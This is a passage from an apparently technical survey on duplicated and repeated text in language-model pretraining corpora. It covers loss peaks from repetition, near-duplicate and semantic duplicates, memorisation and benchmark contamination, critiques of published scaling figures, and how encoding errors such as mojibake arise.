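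Chudnovsky and colleagues criticise this design because every model received the same number of tokens, regardless of size. They give that number as 300 billion in one passage and 100 billion in another. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, or 16 billion tokens for the 800-million-parameter model. Both figures are far higher, so the result applies to models trained on many more tokens than is usual for their size.

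According to Chudnovsky and colleagues, Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeating a whole corpus for up to about four passes, or epochs, was nearly as good as training on the same amount of fresh text. This is consistent with the 2022 result, where the harm came from repeating a thousandth of the data a hundred times.

### The most damaging number of repeats

Chudnovsky and colleagues tested the cases in between. They trained models of six sizes, from 34 to 344 million parameters, on educational web pages that other developers had already deduplicated. In every run with repeats, 10 per cent of the training tokens came from a pool of repeated documents. They varied only the number of repeats, so the more often each document was repeated, the fewer documents the pool contained. They mixed the copies at random among the other documents and kept the test text out of the training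 data.

Loss was highest at an intermediate number of repeats. At this peak, it was 1.0 to 4.2 per cent higher than in a run without repeats, with a median of 3.1 per cent. Beyond the peak, loss fell again as the pool shrank, though only slightly in some series.

The worst setting depended on model size. The 34-million-parameter model did worst with about 1,400 repeats of a pool of only 50,000 tokens. For the 344-million-parameter model it was about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens. The length of training had little effect on the location of the peak. Chudnovsky and colleagues fit the worst number of repeats with

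R = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ · N^−0.96,

where N is the number of parameters. The formula gives about seven repeats for a model with 8 billion parameters, which is low enough to cover many ordinary web pages. However, it gives less than one repeat above roughly 62 billion parameters, which makes no sense, and Chudnovsky and colleagues warn against using it as an exact tool for very large models.

Including the tables that convert tokens to and from the model's internal numbers in the parameter counts adds to the doubt. These tables hold about 29 million of the smallest model's 34 million parameters. Without them, the largest model is 34 times the size of the smallest instead of 10 times, and the two peaks above imply an exponent nearer −0.6, so the most harmful number of repeats would fall more slowly as models grow.

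Each setting had only one run, but the peaks are too large to be chance. The largest model's worst loss was almost 0.1 above its baseline, while models of similar size that differ only in random seed typically vary by less than 0.01. The exact location of each peak is less certain, because the peaks are broad and the experimenters tried only some repeat counts.

### From loss to wasted compute

A rise of 3 per cent in loss sounds small. Compute-equivalent loss expresses it as a share of wasted compute. The calculation needs a scaling law for clean runs, and Chudnovsky and colleagues fit one to their six models without repeats:

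L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵ · C^−0.317.

C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, about six per parameter per token. The constant 2.365 is the floor, which corresponds to E in the earlier scaling law.

The 344-million-parameter model trained on 6.88 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Of these, 0.69 billion were repeats, drawn from a pool of about 4.5 million tokens that the model saw about 155 times. Training used 6 × 344 million × 6.88 billion operations, or 1.42 × 10¹⁹. At that compute, the second term of the formula is 0.564, so a run without repeats should reach a loss of 2.93.

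The run with the worst repeats ended about 0.65 above the floor, at a loss of about 3.02. To find how much clean compute gives that loss, divide the two distances from the floor and undo the exponent:

(0.564 / 0.65)^(1/0.317) ≈ 0.64.

A run without the repeats would have needed 64 per cent of the compute, so the repeats wasted 36 per cent. Chudnovsky and colleagues report 33 per cent. Rounding explains the difference, because a distance of 0.64 instead of 0.65 gives exactly 33 per cent, and rounding the exponent can also change the result by several percentage points.

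If the repeated tokens had taught the model nothing, the run would have wasted about 10 per cent of its compute. The other 23 points mean the repeats also undid some of what the model learned from the fresh text.

The waste grows with model size, from 19 per cent for the smallest model to 33 per cent for the largest. Converted back into loss, however, the gap shrinks from about 0.17 for the smallest model to 0.08 for the largest. This is because larger models are on a flatter part of the curve, where even a small improvement in loss takes a lot of compute.

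For the same reason, the 33 per cent depends heavily on the fitted floor. Near the floor, a 1 per cent change in the distance to it changes the compute by about 3 per cent. The fit has three constants and only six data points. Chudnovsky and colleagues report that the figure holds up when they leave out one point at a time, but they treat it as an estimate and are more confident in the peak. They also write that the smaller models' figures are less certain because those models are closer to the floor, but their formula puts smaller models further from it, with the smallest about 2.4 above.

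### Why the damage has a peak

Chudnovsky and colleagues found the same peak in linear regression, a far simpler kind of learning, which suggests that the peak isn't specific to language models. In their setup, each example is a list of random numbers, and the correct answer is a fixed weighted sum of all the numbers. The learner receives only the first m numbers and estimates their weights, so the remaining numbers act like noise in the answers.

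This noise differs from one fresh example to the next, so it mostly averages out. Copies of a repeated example all have the same noise, so averaging over them doesn't reduce it, and the learner fits it as if it were a pattern found in many separate examples.

Suppose there are n fresh examples and d others that appear r times each. The matrix C_u holds the sums of squares and products of the visible numbers over the fresh examples, and C_d holds the same sums over the repeated ones, counted once. The expected error on new examples, as a multiple of the part that no learner could avoid, is

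1 + tr[(C_u + rC_d)⁻¹ (C_u + r²C_d) (C_u + rC_d)⁻¹],

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The harm comes from r². If the copies had been independent examples, that r² would be a plain r.

The peak is easiest to understand when fresh examples far outnumber the visible numbers and the repeated pool is small. Each extra copy then pulls the estimate further towards the noise in that example, but by less each time. When r is n/m, the estimate has absorbed about half of that noise, and it absorbs nearly all of it only when r is much larger. Because the total number of repeats is fixed, more copies of each example also mean fewer repeated examples. Beyond about n/m copies, the drop in the number of repeated examples outweighs the extra noise absorbed from each one, and the overall damage falls. A learner with a larger m therefore reaches its peak at fewer repeats of a larger pool.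 The language models show the same trend.

### Duplicates in meaning

MinHash finds only shared wording, so an English article and its French translation both stay in a corpus after deduplication. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that a strong enough model treats such pairs much like exact copies. Several of these researchers also worked on the repetition experiments above.

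Kazdan and colleagues' evidence comes from comparing gradients. A text's gradient gives the direction and relative amount by which training on it would adjust each parameter. If two texts have similar gradients, the model learns mostly the same thing from both. The researchers took 1,000 English web texts and altered each in several ways, such as dropping 5 per cent of the words, capitalising every other letter, or translating the text into Chinese, French or German. They then compared the gradient of each original with those of its altered versions, using pairs of unrelated English texts as a baseline.

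In weak models, the gradients of a text and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English texts. They depended mainly on surface features, such as language or capitalization. In stronger models, the translation's gradient was consistently closer to the original's. This change happened gradually during training and took fewer steps in larger models. Whether two documents count as duplicates therefore depends partly on the model being trained.

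Kazdan and colleagues summarise the consequence in a formula. Suppose a model reads n documents that express only K different meanings, all equally common. Let ρ be the share of the gradient's variation that comes from meaning, between 0 and 1. The documents are then worth about

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

independent ones. For 10 million documents and one million meanings, a weak model with ρ = 0.1 gets the equivalent of 5 million independent documents. A stronger one with ρ = 0.5 gets only about 1.7 million from the same corpus.

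Larger corpora also contain more pairs of documents that are close in meaning. Kazdan and colleagues mapped about 190 million web documents to points, with similar meanings closer together, and measured the distance from each document to its nearest neighbour. In samples of up to about a million documents, this distance shrank at a steady rate as the corpus grew, but above 10 million it shrank much faster. In a corpus of text written by language models, the faster decline began at about a tenth of that size. Larger models are better at recognising duplicates in meaning, and they are also trained on more of them because they usually train on more text.

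No experiment in the paper measures the harm from such duplicates. Kazdan and colleagues lacked the budget to train models large enough to recognise them, so they used exact repeats as a stand-in. They sampled documents with replacement from pools of between 100,000 and 100 million, and trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters. When the pool was small, repeats barely raised the loss of the smallest models but raised it more and more as model size increased, so testing a corpus only on small models would have missed the problem.

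Kazdan and colleagues call exact repeats a worst case. A translation teaches the model another language, and a paraphrase shows it another way to make the same point. The gradients are good evidence that translations and paraphrases are partly redundant for strong models, but not that developers should delete them.

### The claim of a hundredfold saving

The largest reported benefit of deduplication comes from Ardalani and colleagues' experiments on QualityPajama, their collection of 23 datasets. The best cleaning method in these experiments depends on scale and on whether a developer is limited by compute, text or model size. At the compute used to train Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the best number of tokens per parameter differs by a factor of up to 182 between their fitted curves.

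They report that removing exact copies keeps 83 per cent of the data and makes training 100 times more compute-efficient. They also report that training after near-duplicate removal, with a similarity threshold of 0.7, needs a tenth of the compute used after exact deduplication, and 300 times less than with no deduplication. These figures can't all be right for the same loss, because the first two compute ratios imply a 1,000-fold saving over no deduplication.

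A ratio like this comes from two fitted curves of loss against compute, one for each corpus. It is the compute needed to reach a chosen loss on one curve divided by the compute needed on the other. The ratio changes with the chosen loss, and Ardalani and colleagues don't say which loss they used.

The chart extends its curves to 10³⁵ operations, far beyond the evidence. In the filtering experiments, the largest models had 8 billion parameters and the longest runs used 40 billion tokens, which together come to about 2 × 10²¹ operations. With the constants printed beside the curves, exact deduplication reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 14 at the scale of the largest runs. The factor reaches 100 only near a loss of 1.2, where the corpus with duplicates needs more than 10²⁸ operations, on the order of a thousand times the compute of Llama 3.1. Another chart in the same paper has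 a larger constant for the corpus with duplicates, which puts the factor above 100 even at the scale of the real runs, so the published constants don't give a single estimate.

The fitted floor E, which is 0.50 for the corpus before deduplication and 0.05 after exact deduplication, also has a large effect. If both corpora had a floor of 0.50 and nothing else changed, the factor at the largest runs would fall from 14 to about 7, and the saving at a loss of 1.2 would disappear.

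We have no good reason to trust the lower floor. Ardalani and colleagues fitted the standard formula to 299 pairs of training and test text, and the floor, E, came out below 0.1 in 59 per cent of them, which they call incompatible with theory. Their more stable fitting method cuts that share to about 3 per cent, and they find it preserves the general differences between cleaning methods. But the hundredfold figure comes from the standard fit, and they give no new figure from the stable one.

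The printed constants also predict a loss of 7.7 for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens of the corpus with duplicates, while the 344-million-parameter model in the repetition experiments should reach 2.9 with much less training. Different test texts can't plausibly explain such a large gap. Perhaps the constants are averages over several test collections, in which case they may not describe any real curve.

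The claim that removing exact copies helps is believable because the injection experiments support it. The factor of 100 is not a reliable measure of how much it helps.

### Why removing every duplicate can backfire

Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token English corpus, from 96 Common Crawl dumps. They expected the best version to have no duplicates. To test each choice, they trained two 1.71-billion-parameter models on each version of the corpus, using different seeds and data samples.

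They first deduplicated across all the dumps together, starting with the newest and working back. The oldest dumps lost as much as 90 per cent of their text, because most of their pages also appeared in newer ones. About 4 trillion tokens remained. Models trained on 350 billion of these tokens scored barely better on benchmarks than models trained on the data before deduplication, and well below models trained on RefinedWeb, an older public corpus.

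To find out why, Penedo and colleagues looked at one dump from 2013. Deduplication had kept 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text on its own, which left 171 billion tokens, then trained one model on this text and another on the kept text. The first model did better. The kept text had more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

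Useful pages tend to stay online for years, so they appear in many dumps. Deduplication deletes them from the older dumps but keeps a page of keywords that disappeared after a month, because that page has no later copy.

Penedo and colleagues then deduplicated each dump separately, so a page could remain once in every dump that contained it. This left 20 trillion tokens, and the resulting models matched those trained on RefinedWeb. Several milder forms of deduplication across dumps did no better. To explain this, they suggest that most of the benefit comes from removing huge clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing clusters of fewer than about 100 copies can do harm. Ardalani and colleagues also deduplicated only within each dump, so the savings they report are not evidence for removing duplicates across dumps.

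The FineWeb test hardly measures the effect of repetition itself, though, because each model saw a random 350 billion of the 20 trillion tokens, less than 2 per cent. A page with a copy in all 96 dumps would appear about 1.7 times in such a sample. A model trained on all 20 trillion tokens would see all 96 copies, and for a model of that size, the formula from the repetition experiments gives about 32 as the most harmful number of repeats. The FineWeb test is still strong evidence that deduplication across dumps made the mix of pages worse.

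*DataComp-LM* (2024) reports similar evidence from another corpus, DCLM-Baseline. Its developers had deduplicated it in 100 separate parts. A later MinHash pass over the whole corpus still found many duplicates, but they had no apparent effect on benchmark scores. The paper suggests that only large amounts of duplication may do harm, or that thorough deduplication may also delete many good documents, and the 2013 dump supports the second explanation.

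For their later corpus, FineWeb2, Penedo and colleagues deduplicated each language across all the dumps, then put some of the repetition back, a step they call rehydration. They chose how many times to repeat a document based on the size of its cluster of duplicates and how often their quality filters rejected documents from clusters of that size. Documents from the cluster size with the lowest rejection rate appear ten times. Those from sizes with an above-average rate appear once, and the rest fall in between.

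An earlier scheme by Tang and colleagues gave the most repeats to the documents with the most copies. Penedo and colleagues avoided this because the most-copied pages were usually of lower quality. They tested their own scheme on nine languages, using a 1.46-billion-parameter model for each. Deduplication helped in most languages but by very different amounts, and rehydration generally raised scores further, even where deduplication had done little. Ordinary deduplication therefore discards useful information about how many copies of a document were on the web.

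### The value of a second copy

How much performance a model loses when a developer keeps a second copy of a document depends on what the model would otherwise train on. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) separates two comparisons that earlier work had often mixed. Comparing several passes over a text with a single pass shows what the extra passes add, while comparing them with an equal amount of fresh text shows how much performance is lost by repeating text.

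In the first comparison, they trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes. They then worked out how much fresh text would have lowered the loss as much as the extra passes did. A token in the second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about

2.7 · (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D is the total number of training tokens, repeats included. That is about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 300.

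In the second comparison, the extra loss followed

0.0203 · z^1.07, with z = (R − 1) · N/U,

for R passes over U unique tokens. N here counts all parameters, including the token tables. Chai and Xiong measure loss in bits per byte of text, and 0.01 bits per byte is about 0.03 in the per-token loss used so far. A 300-million-parameter model that reads 1.5 billion unique tokens four times has z = 0.6 and loses about 0.012 bits per byte. If it reads 375 million tokens sixteen times, it trains on just as many tokens, but z is 12 and the cost is about 0.29.

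The formula explains why earlier results seemed to conflict. z is small for Muennighoff and colleagues' four passes and very large for a tiny set of documents repeated a hundred times. The formula also explains why the effect of model size differed between studies. When every model had the same billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion, but it stayed near four on web pages when Chai and Xiong gave larger models proportionally more unique text.

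Most corpora repeat only some of their documents. To test this case, Chai and Xiong filled half of the training budget with text that appeared eight times. This raised loss by 0.032 bits per byte for a model of 45 million parameters and by 0.022 for one of 1.2 billion. When the text appeared only twice, the increase was at most 0.004 at any model size. The smaller increase in the larger model fits the earlier repetition experiments, where larger models also had a smaller loss gap.

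The arrangement of the copies also matters. Repeating each block of text several times in a row, instead of once per pass, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Shuffling the blocks within each pass changed it by less than 0.01. Code could also be repeated fewer times than prose without harm, probably because it is more predictable.

Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, a common technique that keeps parameters small and reduces the harm from repetition. Developers who use it can probably repeat text more often than these formulas suggest. Chai and Xiong also trained only small models and measured only loss, not benchmark scores.

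At a fixed budget, no tested mixture of fresh and repeated text was better than fresh text alone, but the fresh text came from the same source as the repeats and was equally good. In the 2013 dump, however, the pages without later copies were worse than those that deduplication had removed. A second copy of a good page is worth keeping if the alternative is a page of keywords, but not if another good page is available.

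## What repeated documents do to memorisation and test scores

An extra copy of a page may barely change a model's average loss but still make the model much more likely to reproduce that page word for word. Researchers therefore test memorisation on the repeated passages.

### Copied text before and after deduplication

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters on different versions of the web corpus C4. One version was the original, one had no near duplicates, and one had no repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. Each model generated 100,000 samples without a prompt. A token counted as copied if it belonged to a run of 50 tokens from the training data. After one pass over the corpus, copied tokens made up 1.9 per cent of the output from the model trained on the original version. The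 figure was 0.19 per cent for the model trained without near duplicates and 0.14 per cent for the one trained without repeated passages. On test pages with no near duplicate in C4, all three models predicted the text about equally well.

Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, measured how often models reproduce a passage depending on how many copies are in the training data. Models produced passages with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as passages with one copy, which they rarely produced. Drawing passages at random from the training data would make the difference only tenfold. Deduplication cut the amount of text the models copied about twentyfold, but this is not independent confirmation of Lee and colleagues' findings because it used two of their models.

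Because a model may hold text that it seldom produces unprompted, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, gave models the opening of a training passage and checked whether the most likely continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. The models had 125 million to 6 billion parameters and were all trained on The Pile. The share of matches rose by about 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size, and rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies of the passage in the training data. It also rose with prompt length, and the largest model completed 33 per cent of the passages from 50 tokens of context and 65 per cent from 450. *Shared Path* (2025) found the same effect of prompt length in multilingual models, with a few exceptions.

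Those percentages come from a sample that deliberately over-represents repeated text, so they don't describe The Pile as a whole. Natural duplicates also can't show on their own whether repetition causes memorisation, because text with thousands of copies is often a licence or a template, which might be easy to memorise anyway. To separate the two effects, researchers have to choose at random how many times each text is repeated.

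### Hubble

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, did this with eight core models. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, each on 100 billion and on 500 billion tokens of an already deduplicated web corpus. For each combination of model size and token count, they trained a standard model and a "perturbed" one, whose training text differed only in the inserted passages.

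The insertions resemble text that causes trouble in practice. They include passages from books and recent Wikipedia articles, invented biographies with details such as birthdays and email addresses, and benchmark questions. The researchers randomly assigned most texts to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and first removed matching documents from the corpus to keep the counts accurate. Together, the copies made up only 0.08 per cent of the smaller corpus and 0.016 per cent of the larger. The perturbed models did no worse on general benchmarks.

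The texts with zero copies serve as a control. If a model has kept no trace of an inserted text, its loss on that text should be lower than its loss on a control text only half the time. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues report these rates:

| Copies | Little-read books | Biographies | Questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
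| 1 | 54% | 54% | 53% |
| 4 | 56% | 65% | 63% |
| 16 | 73% | 90% | 86% |
| 64 | 99.6% | 100% | 100% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A single copy of a text among 500 billion tokens left almost no detectable trace, but practically every text with 64 copies was detectable. More sensitive methods raised some of the detection figures for numbers of copies in between, for example from 86 to 94 per cent for MMLU questions with 16 copies, but detection of a single copy remained close to chance.

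A model can have a lower loss on a repeated passage without being able to recite it. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage lowered the loss measurably, but verbatim reproduction increased only at 16 copies or more. Extraction also depends on what the attacker already knows. With 16 copies of a biography, the same model picked out a missing detail almost every time when the prompt contained the rest of the biography, and much less often when it contained only the name. Wei and colleagues treat all such results as lower bounds, because a better prompt might extract more.

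Corpus size changed the results considerably. On nearly all tests, the model trained on the larger corpus memorised less from the same number of copies. Sixteen copies, for example, amount to one per 6 billion tokens in the smaller corpus and one per 31 billion in the larger. Wei and colleagues conclude that the risk of memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. Model size also matters, since the larger model memorised more than the smaller one from identical data.

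Memorisation also depends on when the copies appear in training. In six further runs with 1-billion-parameter models, Wei and colleagues inserted the texts during only part of training. The finished model had not memorised the texts when all the copies came in the first quarter, but when they came in the last quarter it had memorised more than when they were spread throughout training. A corpus listing that gives only the number of copies therefore leaves out much of what determines memorisation.

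### Why exact matching misses much of the effect

Counts of exact copies also leave out passages that differ in a few words. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much these near duplicates contribute to memorisation. They made artificial passages of 100 tokens, added altered copies to the training text of four existing models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and continued training. They found how many exact copies would have left an equally strong trace of the original passage. Dividing that number by the number of altered copies gives the exact-copy equivalent, ρ, so a near duplicate with ρ = 0.5 counts for half an exact copy.

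With 10 of the 100 tokens replaced, ρ was between 0.60 and 0.65 in the models for which the paper gives figures. With half the tokens replaced, it was still 0.13 to 0.19. When a random token separated each block of 20 original tokens, ρ stayed high, at 0.83.

Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. Paraphrases written by other language models had a ρ of 0.13 to 0.34, while copies with 15 tokens replaced by random ones, which damages the meaning, had a ρ of 0.43. The models tested were small and had been given extra training, and larger models trained from scratch may respond more to meaning.

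The usual filter for repeated passages matches identical runs of 50 tokens. Changing tokens 34 and 67 in a copy of a 100-token passage leaves no identical run longer than 33 tokens, so the filter misses the copy, although it still has most of an exact copy's effect on memorisation. Ordinary web text contains many near-copies like this. Wikipedia's articles on French communes, for example, follow one template with different names and figures.

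Shilov and colleagues looked for variants in SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token corpus whose developers had already removed near-duplicate documents. They chose 100-token sequences with about 1,000 exact copies each. On average, each sequence also had about 4,000 variants within 14 edits. In the experiments, variants this close had a ρ of 0.6 or more. If the contributions simply add up, the variants contribute as much as at least 2,400 exact copies, more than twice the number actually present. An average of 2,500 variants within 20 edits survived a simulated 50-token filter.

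Near duplicates cast some doubt on the earlier copy counts. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) found that almost 30 per cent of duplicated sequences in The Pile had at least one additional near duplicate that differed by four tokens or fewer. Studies that count only exact copies in The Pile will sometimes overestimate the effect of each copy, because they attribute the effect of near duplicates to the exact copies.

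A model can complete a passage that its training text never contained in full, as *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* reported in 2025. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* while training a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. The model completed 74.4 per cent of the test sequences word for word, although a search of the training text for exact matches would have found none of them.

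Wei and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter model on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies. At high numbers of copies, it was better than the model trained on exact copies at supplying a person's details from the name alone. Varied wording weakens memory of a particular sentence but can make the fact easier to retrieve, which is useful for historical dates but harmful for private details such as home addresses.

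### Leaked test questions

When a benchmark question is also in the training corpus, the model can answer it from memory, and the score then overstates its ability. Held-out loss has the same weakness. Lee and colleagues found that 4.6 per cent of C4's official test pages were near duplicates of training pages, as were 14.4 per cent of the test pages in RealNews, a news corpus.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured the inflation by scattering multiple-choice questions and their answers through the training text. The questions came from seven benchmarks, and a comparable set stayed out of training. The models had the customary 20 training tokens per parameter. Subtracting the score on the unseen questions gives the inflation in percentage points:

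| Model size | Score on unseen questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 124 million | 42.2% | +5.9 | +14.7 | +38.5 | +54.2 |
| 350 million | 44.7% | +11.0 | +25.2 | +44.5 | +50.8 |
| 774 million | 49.2% | +15.6 | +32.1 | +43.8 | +46.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | +15.6 | +30.3 | +39.8 | +43.3 |

Scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so the gains at 144 copies shrink as the models improve. Four copies of the leaked questions were enough to make a 774-million-parameter model score far higher than a model twice its size trained without them. One copy of 10,000 questions takes up only about 0.003 per cent of the smaller model's training tokens.

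Most current models train on many more tokens per parameter, and their scores are inflated less. Bordt and Pawelczyk's 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on 210 billion tokens, seven times the customary amount. Four copies raised its score by about 1 point, and 144 copies raised it by 19 points.

Forgetting is part of the reason. Bordt and colleagues inserted questions into a short stretch of a small model's training and then continued with fresh text. After five times the usual amount of further training, even questions inserted 144 times gave no advantage. When the later training instead cycled through the same 100 million tokens, some of the advantage remained. They also added four copies of several benchmarks to a partly trained model with 7 billion parameters, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. After 13 per cent of the remaining training, 87 per cent of that gain had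 disappeared.

Weight decay helps to explain this, because it shrinks what remains of each past update at every later step. If γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and λ the strength of the decay, then an update made T steps ago keeps only

(1 − γλ)ᵀ ≈ e^(−γλT)

of its original size. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, about 5 per cent remains after 100,000 steps. In the experiments, models forgot faster than this. From the published settings, Bordt and colleagues estimate that Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters has probably forgotten the first tenth of its training data. That is a rough guide, since early updates also influence all the later ones.

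Bordt and colleagues found that scores were inflated most on questions whose copies were evenly spaced through training, whereas Hubble's models memorised most when the copies came at the end. Hubble is the better evidence on late exposure because it confined all copies to one quarter of training, while Bordt and colleagues compared questions whose copies had fallen early or late by chance.

It seems to take more copies to raise scores on tests in which the model writes out a full solution. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text plus up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. Up to ten copies had almost no effect on scores, but around 100 copies raised them sharply. The gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed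 the numbers, so the models had memorised solutions without learning usable mathematics. However, a hundred copies of MATH is an extreme amount, at about 140 million tokens, or 2 per cent of the largest model's training text and a fifth of the smallest one's.

Hubble's models likewise became more accurate on leaked questions, on some benchmarks after a single copy, but mostly did not improve on other questions from the same benchmark. On WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank test of common sense, they did worse on leaked questions presented in a new format than on questions they had never seen.

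None of this has kept leaks out of recent models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four public base models, which are released for others to build on. Each model answered a benchmark question and then kept writing. A different test question counted as leaked if the model wrote it out in full with its reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96 per cent of the programming problems in HumanEval and 85 per cent of the science questions in OpenBookQA. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9 per cent of the HumanEval problems and none of the OpenBookQA questions.

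Marking every leaked question as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's model lost 1.5 points. The adjustment is harsh because ERNIE could surely have solved some of the leaked problems without having memorised them, yet its HumanEval score dropped from 100 to 3.7. The test also misses any leaked question that a model remembers but doesn't recite. The number of copies in ERNIE's corpus is unknown, but the effect of a few early copies fades quickly in the experiments, so there were probably many copies or they came late in training.

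### How many copies to keep

Whether memorisation is harmful depends on the text. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* describes a 127-page exhibit from the lawsuit The New York Times filed against OpenAI in December 2023, in which GPT-4 continued the newspaper's articles word for word. Later models also memorise text. According to The Atlantic's *AI's Memorization Crisis* (2026), researchers at Stanford and Yale showed that versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had stored large portions of some of the books they were trained on.

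Models also need to memorise. In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out that answering questions about the world or writing any language fluently requires remembering facts and short phrases. Lee and colleagues give a public figure's words as an example of text that a model perhaps should memorise. They also warn that deduplication may delete a repeated line that names a source but keep the content that came from it.

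Bordt and Pawelczyk tried to control directly how often the facts they wanted a model to learn appeared in its training data. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured how likely the model was to produce certain invented facts, then added more or fewer texts about them to the upcoming training data. The method can steer how much a model learns, but by the end this model answered only 25 per cent of questions about the facts correctly.

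Developers have to set a limit on copies for their particular model and corpus, and should count near duplicates towards it. No single limit suits every text. Dolma 3 repeats its best web pages up to seven times, and the FineWeb2 scheme goes up to ten. In Hubble's larger model, text repeated about this often shows memorisation somewhere between faint and clear. Dolma 3 is twelve times the size of Hubble's larger corpus, so each copy is a smaller share of the data, but a larger model would memorise more.

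Even one copy of private data is hard to justify, and deduplication would leave that copy in the corpus, so developers need to find and delete the text itself. They should also remove benchmark questions completely, including reworded versions. For copyrighted books and articles that a developer is allowed to use, keeping one copy and placing it early in training reduces the risk of verbatim copying. Repetition is better used for facts that the model should know, preferably through pages that state them in different words.

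## Garbled text, broken encodings and unusable tokens

Deduplication removes unreadable text from a corpus only if that text repeats. The database catalog lists broken encodings alongside typos and scanning errors because all of them put wrong characters into a stored value. Random noise gives a model that predicts the next token no pattern to learn, but an encoding error follows a fixed rule, so the model can learn the garbled form like any other spelling. A word can also have two different byte sequences that look identical on screen, and neither contains a wrong character.

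### How "é" becomes "Ã©"

Computers store text as bytes, which programmers usually write as two-digit hexadecimal numbers from 00 to FF. An encoding is the rule that links bytes to characters. Latin-1, an older encoding for western European languages, stores "é" as the single byte E9. UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web today, uses two bytes for the same letter. The letter's Unicode number is 11101001 in binary. UTF-8 pads this to eleven digits with leading zeros, splits it into 00011 and 101001, and puts 110 before the first part and 10 before the second. The resulting bytes are 11000011 and 10101001, or C3 A9.

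A program that wrongly assumes Latin-1 reads each of those bytes as a separate character. C3 is "Ã" in Latin-1 and A9 is "©". If the program then saves the page as UTF-8, the mistake becomes permanent:

| Step | Bytes | Text on screen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct UTF-8 | 63 61 66 C3 A9 | café |
| The same bytes read as Latin-1 | 63 61 66 C3 A9 | cafÃ© |
| That text saved as UTF-8 | 63 61 66 C3 83 C2 A9 | cafÃ© |

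The accented letter now takes up four bytes, and repeating the mistake would make it eight. The long runs of "amp" that Elazar and colleagues found in web corpora probably come from a similar repeated error.

This error loses no information, so a repair program can reverse it. The opposite mistake, reading a Latin-1 page as UTF-8, destroys information. Latin-1 stores "é" as the byte E9, which in UTF-8 can only start a three-byte character, so the program finds an invalid sequence and usually replaces it with "�". It does the same for "ê". The French verbs "pécher" (to sin) and "pêcher" (to fish) both become "p�cher", and only the context shows which one the writer meant.

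### One word, two byte sequences

Unicode has two valid ways to write "é". It can be a single character, with the UTF-8 bytes C3 A9, or a plain "e" followed by a combining accent, with the bytes 65 CC 81. The word "café" is therefore five bytes long in the first form and six in the second.

Many tokenizers work directly on bytes, and joining a text's tokens gives back exactly the same bytes. The two forms of "café" have different bytes, so they must produce different tokens, and the model has to learn that they mean the same thing. Developers can prevent this with Unicode normalisation, which converts every text to one form. Stronger versions of normalisation also merge characters that only resemble each other. They helpfully turn the joined "ﬁ" that is common in text from PDFs into "fi", but they also turn "x²" into "x2", which ruins a formula.

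Mixed forms can also hide duplicates. Suppose two copies of a French page differ only in how they store accents, and one word in ten has an accent. Only the five-word sequences with no accented word, about 59 per cent of them, would match across the copies, giving a Jaccard similarity of 0.42. With FineWeb2's MinHash settings, such a pair would have about a 1 per cent chance of matching, unless the program normalises the text first.

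### What random tokens cost

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, tested the simplest kind of garbled text, random tokens. They trained 124-million-parameter models, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. They added random tokens to make up 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the training data. They drew these almost evenly from the whole vocabulary, but made about 100 vocabulary entries more frequent because they had seen such peaks in real garbled pages.

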